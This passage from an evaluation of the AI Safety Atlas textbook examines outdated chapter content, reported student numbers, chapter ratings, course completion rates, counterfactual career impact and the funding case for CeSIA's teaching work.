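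Someone reading alone has nobody to correct their misunderstandings or raise objections they hadn't thought of, and no weekly meeting to keep them going. Writing out the opposing argument helps a little, but people are not very good at finding holes in their own reasoning. Even one other reader would help a lot, and two people can work through the guide's questions and statements in 45 minutes.

### Checking a chapter's age

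CeSIA acknowledged in its funding request that the field could change faster than its staff could update the book by hand. Organisers should therefore check each chapter before assigning it, starting with the date at the top of the web page. For example, *Chapter 04* (Martinet, 2024) says that Governance was last updated on 10 December 2024.

The date doesn't show which passages are outdated. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a section of that chapter, still says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI will shape the future of American AI development, although the Trump administration has since revoked the order. CeSIA notes this on the chapter's opening page, but only in the list of corrections to the audio version. *Chapter 4* contains a second draft of the chapter, by Martinet, Grey and Cizem, with newer sources and its own facilitation guide. An organiser should compare the two drafts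 and tell everyone which to read.

You can quickly find old passages by searching for the names of AI models and for words such as "currently" and "recently". In Evaluations, this search finds a passage on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that they would resist AI for several years at least. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, and the newest result in the chapter is 25.2%, from OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a 2026 model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers and 38% of those in the fourth tier, the hardest.

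The old figure does little harm, because the chapter uses it to show how quickly models outgrow benchmarks, and the new record shows this even more clearly. The passage on hacking is more misleading. Grey and Segerie write that "current models" struggle to develop reliable exploits (working attacks on software flaws), meaning GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. That is no longer true of Mythos, the model that participants studied at the Lyon bootcamp in 2026. A student who relied on the passage would badly underestimate the danger, so the facilitator should assign a recent evaluation report alongside it. Participants could then look for other outdated claims in the chapter.

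## How far the Atlas reaches and what its students gain

CeSIA and the Atlas team have published student numbers, chapter ratings and plenty of praise, but no results from testing what students knew before and after a course. Anyone judging the book must rely on indirect evidence: how many people use it, whether they like it, whether they keep attending sessions, and what they do afterwards.

### How many students?

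In early 2025, the Atlas team wrote on Manifund that over 400 students had adopted its materials in six months. The team seems to have added up yearly figures, which total 460 to 480: 250 students at ML4Good, about 100 on the French university course, about 80 in AI Safety Collab and 30 to 50 at UBC in Vancouver.

The AI Safety Atlas's *Impact* page, undated but from around mid-2025, gives a total of "1000+" students, but its separate figures add up to only about 700. The rest could be students from earlier years, or CeSIA could be including growth it expected, since it wrote that the Collab was "scaling to 1000+".

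Both totals probably include people who never came to a session. AIS Collab Germany, the programme's German branch, reports that 372 people applied for the spring 2025 course, 312 got a place and 236 joined a group. CeSIA's figure of "300+" is closer to the number of places offered than to the number of people who joined. Its earlier figure of 80 is also close to the number of people the Collab accepted in summer 2024, which was 82, and 60 of them came at least once.

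| Course | CeSIA's figure, early 2025 | CeSIA's figure, mid-2025 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 a year | 250 a year | 240, if all 12 camps planned for 2025 had 20 people |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | About 100 a year | About 100 a year | No separate count |
| AI Safety Collab | About 80 | 300+ | 60 attended in summer 2024; 236 joined groups in spring 2025 |
| UBC | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 per cohort | No separate count |

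With the lower numbers for ML4Good and the Collab, the mid-2025 total is a little over 600. Even this total counts people on courses, some of whom may never have opened the Atlas. Only one ML4Good camp, in Singapore, is known to have required it.

The ML4Good figure may also be too high for 2026. *Spring '26 bootcamps* advertised camps in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada, and ML4Good (2026) announced four more in Europe for the autumn, with one in East Asia likely to follow. If South Africa had two camps in spring and the other three countries had one each, the total for 2026 would be nine or ten camps and 180 to 200 participants.

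CeSIA also projects 7,300 independent readers a year from its website statistics. That is exactly 20 a day, so the figure may be a daily average multiplied by 365. CeSIA doesn't say whether a reader has to finish a chapter or only open a page. It mentions "independent learners and students" when describing the figure, so adding the 7,300 to the course total could count some people twice.

### Do students like it?

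By early 2025, students had rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. The team's target is 4.5, both for how well students feel they understand a chapter and for how likely they are to recommend it. The team credits the newer chapters' higher ratings to experience and to its new use of AI tools to search hundreds of papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts for relevant material. At that point, it had used the tools only for the Evaluations chapter and parts of the Risks chapter.

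The team doesn't say how many students gave ratings, and dropout could also explain the difference. Evaluations is the fifth chapter, and many people leave a course before week five. Suppose half of a group would rate every chapter 4.2 and the other half would rate every chapter 3.2. The first chapter would average 3.7. If the less satisfied half then left, the fifth would average 4.2, even though it was no better than the first. The team could check this by comparing ratings only from students who had read both chapters.

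Ratings also can't show whether students understood the text. A student who misunderstands deceptive alignment may still find the chapter clear. Praise from specialists is more useful for judging accuracy. Maxime Riche, an AI safety research engineer, called Evaluations a good in-depth introduction.

In its first Manifund application, in 2024, the team reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. It didn't say how many people responded or what question they answered.

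Even if only 20 people answered, about as many as attend one camp, 18 of them would have chosen the draft, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. Whether they had read both texts matters more than the sample size. Someone who had read one BlueDot article and three chapters of the draft couldn't compare the two courses. Segerie had also founded ML4Good and taught at six of its camps, so some participants were probably judging their own teacher's book. They may also have preferred the draft for its convenience, like the students who picked one text over a list of links, and that is weak evidence of how much it taught them.

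### Does a single text keep people on a course?

The authors expected the book's short summaries to reduce dropout, because people who fell behind could still follow the discussion. Grey had seen half the participants in his BlueDot groups leave by the fourth week. By the end, only two or three of 10 to 12 people still came regularly.

The best figures for comparison come from the German Collab, but its report doesn't name the text its groups read. It advises organisers to use stable materials, such as BlueDot's, "until the custom textbook matures". Some groups had therefore probably tried a draft textbook, and the Atlas is the obvious candidate because groups in Germany were already using it by 2024. The summer 2024 course is the more likely one to have used it, because its 82 places closely match the Atlas team's count of Collab students.

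| Course | Reading | Attendance | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey's BlueDot groups | Linked readings | Half gone by week 4 | 2 or 3 of 10 to 12 still regular at the end |
| German Collab, winter 2023 | Not stated | About 90%, falling to 40% | 30 of 63 (48%) |
| German Collab, summer 2024 | Not stated, perhaps the Atlas draft | About 78%, falling to 38%, then 48% | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| AI Safety Collab, "recent cohorts" in late 2025 | Probably Atlas and BlueDot | Not stated | 54% |

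The German groups kept more people than Grey's did, but this is evidence for the Atlas only if they were reading it. If the winter groups used BlueDot's readings, their results would suggest that Grey's groups had lost unusually many people.

Completion rose from 48% to 63% between the two German courses. If the groups did switch to the Atlas in between, the rise is mildly encouraging. But a difference this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. The courses also differed in other ways. Half of those who completed the winter course had studied governance, compared with six of the 38 in summer.

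The survey answers point slightly the other way. Summer participants spent 145 minutes a week preparing, ten more than the winter group, although a clearer text with good summaries should have cut that time. Their average score for recommending the course was 7 out of 10, compared with 7.8 in winter. But only eight people answered the summer survey, so two unhappy participants could account for the whole drop.

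Some of the losses had little to do with the reading. In winter, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended a session, so improving chapter three would not have kept them. In summer, attendance recovered from 38% to 48% at the end, so some of the people who missed weeks six and seven had not dropped out. They may have had exams or been on holiday.

AI Safety Collab reported a 54% completion rate and an average satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10 when it advertised its winter 2026 course. It didn't say how many people either figure was based on. The completion rate lies between the two German results, so there is no sign that more people finished as the book improved. It may also combine technical groups, which read the Atlas, with governance groups, which didn't. Even separate rates for the two tracks wouldn't show whether the Atlas affected completion, because the tracks differed in subject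 as well as text. The Collab could test this by randomly assigning half of its technical groups to the Atlas and half to BlueDot's readings, then comparing how many people in each half were still attending in the last week.

The German report also recommends compulsory exercises, a final quiz and stricter conditions for certificates, so its organisers were at least as worried about participants' effort as about the reading material. The Collab later chose the Atlas, so its staff probably thought the book was ready by August 2025.

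### What would they have done otherwise?

Some people who take a course would have entered AI safety without it. The counterfactual effect is the difference the course made, and most organisers estimate it by asking participants.

In the German surveys, about half of the 18 winter respondents (about nine people) and a quarter of the eight summer respondents (two people) said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. If nobody who skipped the survey would have said the same, those shares fall to 14% of all winter participants and 3% of all summer participants. A quarter of the respondents in each survey were considering a career in the field.

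Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* does this calculation for a programme in which participants work on research projects. Four of 24 respondents, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for no one else, the rate was 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb's estimate was 5% to 10%. The true figure for the German courses probably also lies between the two extremes, but with so few answers it's hard to say where.

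According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of the 342 participants in that year's course were working on AI safety when they joined, and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by the time of the study. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot thinks most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course. It believes the 85 got there sooner because of the course, which is plausible but much harder to check. These students had read the linked syllabus that the Atlas was meant to improve on, so a good number entered the field despite its faults.

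A comparison group would help a lot here, but nobody seems to have used one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined the published material of 17 programmes, including BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and the research fellowship MATS. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The audit didn't cover ML4Good or the Atlas.

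Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. If selectors can barely tell the two groups apart, a later difference in careers is probably due to the programme. The necessary records already exist, and much of the career information is public.

ML4Good would suit this design well because it turns down about 20 people per camp after an interview. A single camp is far too small for a useful comparison, but 12 camps would give about 240 participants and 240 rejected applicants. If 30% of the participants and 20% of the rejected applicants later worked in AI safety, a study of that size would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

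ML4Good replied in the comments that the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment previously used only in a funding application. It said the assessment includes a survey response rate, an adjustment for people who didn't answer and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good had no comparison group but aimed to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort. That would be better evidence than asking alumni what they think they would have done otherwise.

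In other replies, people questioned the method. Ryan Kidd, the early Atlas donor who helps run MATS, argued that MATS exists mainly to get strong people into the field faster and picks the best applicants. He added that MATS's main funder had studied its impact in detail without publishing the results. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good wrote that the three best participants in a camp may matter more than all the rest, and that a comparison of applicants near the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A funder could use the comparison to decide whether to pay for a few more places, but not to judge whether the whole camp was worth running.

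It also couldn't isolate the effect of the Atlas, because camp participants get teaching, contacts and career advice as well as the book. To measure that effect separately, ML4Good would have to vary the preparation reading between otherwise similar camps.

### The case for paying for a textbook

CeSIA's field-building argument draws on the idea of research debt, in which one good explanation spares every newcomer the same work. The Atlas team adds that people who find the field too hard to understand either give up or specialise too early and miss connections between topics. A good textbook should therefore help people become researchers faster. The team also hopes it will help policymakers follow technical questions and make the public more willing to take AI risks seriously.

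Kidd gave a similar reason for the first grant, arguing that AI safety research should grow 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years and that student groups need ready-made courses to help with this. Kidd liked BlueDot's courses but saw no reason for BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety to be the only providers.

However, the argument holds only if the people who save time also stay in the field and do better work than others would have done in their place. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, another introduction for beginners does little to ease the worst shortages, though it could still help an experienced lawyer or manager who is changing fields.

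The case for the Atlas is stronger for people whom courses turn away. According to the first application, BlueDot accepted roughly 200 of more than 1,200 applicants. The other thousand or so could read the Atlas for free. They are also the hardest group to study, because independent readers don't fill in an application form or attend a final session.

A Manifund grant from Kidd and a grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the first six months. Kidd had thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to support the project. By early 2025 the Atlas had one full-time worker, who handled everything from writing to the website, and the team requested funding, with options from €47,000 for six months to €183,000 for a year. The €94,000 option would pay for a year of work on updates to all nine chapters, a new chapter on cooperation between AI systems, at least four videos and better facilitation guides.

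€94,000 comes to €235 each for 400 students, or €94 each for 1,000. These figures are illustrative because the team asked for €94,000 but is not known to have raised that amount. They also leave out teaching, which costs far more. An ML4Good place cost about €1,500 in 2025.

Students would have to save more hours to justify the full budget than to justify the writing time alone. At the €25 an hour that the team proposed to pay facilitators, the full €94,000 is equivalent to 3,760 hours. To cover the year's work, 400 students would each have to save about nine and a half hours, or 1,000 students a little under four. Saving four hours over an eight-week course seems realistic, but nine and a half is a lot to expect when students spend a little over two hours a week preparing. To justify its budget, the book therefore has to reach the larger audience or offer benefits beyond saved time, such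 as better understanding.

ML4Good has its own funding. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025) lists a grant of £114,504 from January 2025, following earlier support in May 2024. At about €30,000 a camp, the grant would pay for four or five camps. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, may soon ask for better evidence. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Thomas-Walters quotes the funder as considering clearer standards for how such groups monitor their results.

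### Is teaching still central to CeSIA?

Probably not. CeSIA's three current tracks all concern policy, and teaching, which had equal billing in the founding plan, now continues alongside them.

Teaching may still help the policy work. ML4Good says its alumni have found jobs at CeSIA and the European Commission, among other places, and a lawyer or official who has read the Evaluations chapter is better prepared to argue about what the AI Act should require. But a small organisation with an urgent campaign can easily put off revising a textbook, and this one needs revising often.

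Kidd wrote when making the first grant that the Atlas would eventually need long-term funding and a permanent home, and might work better as a wiki. If the money ran out, an established course provider such as BlueDot could still use the text. The planned MIT License would allow that, and would also let a university group correct an old chapter for its own students without waiting for CeSIA.
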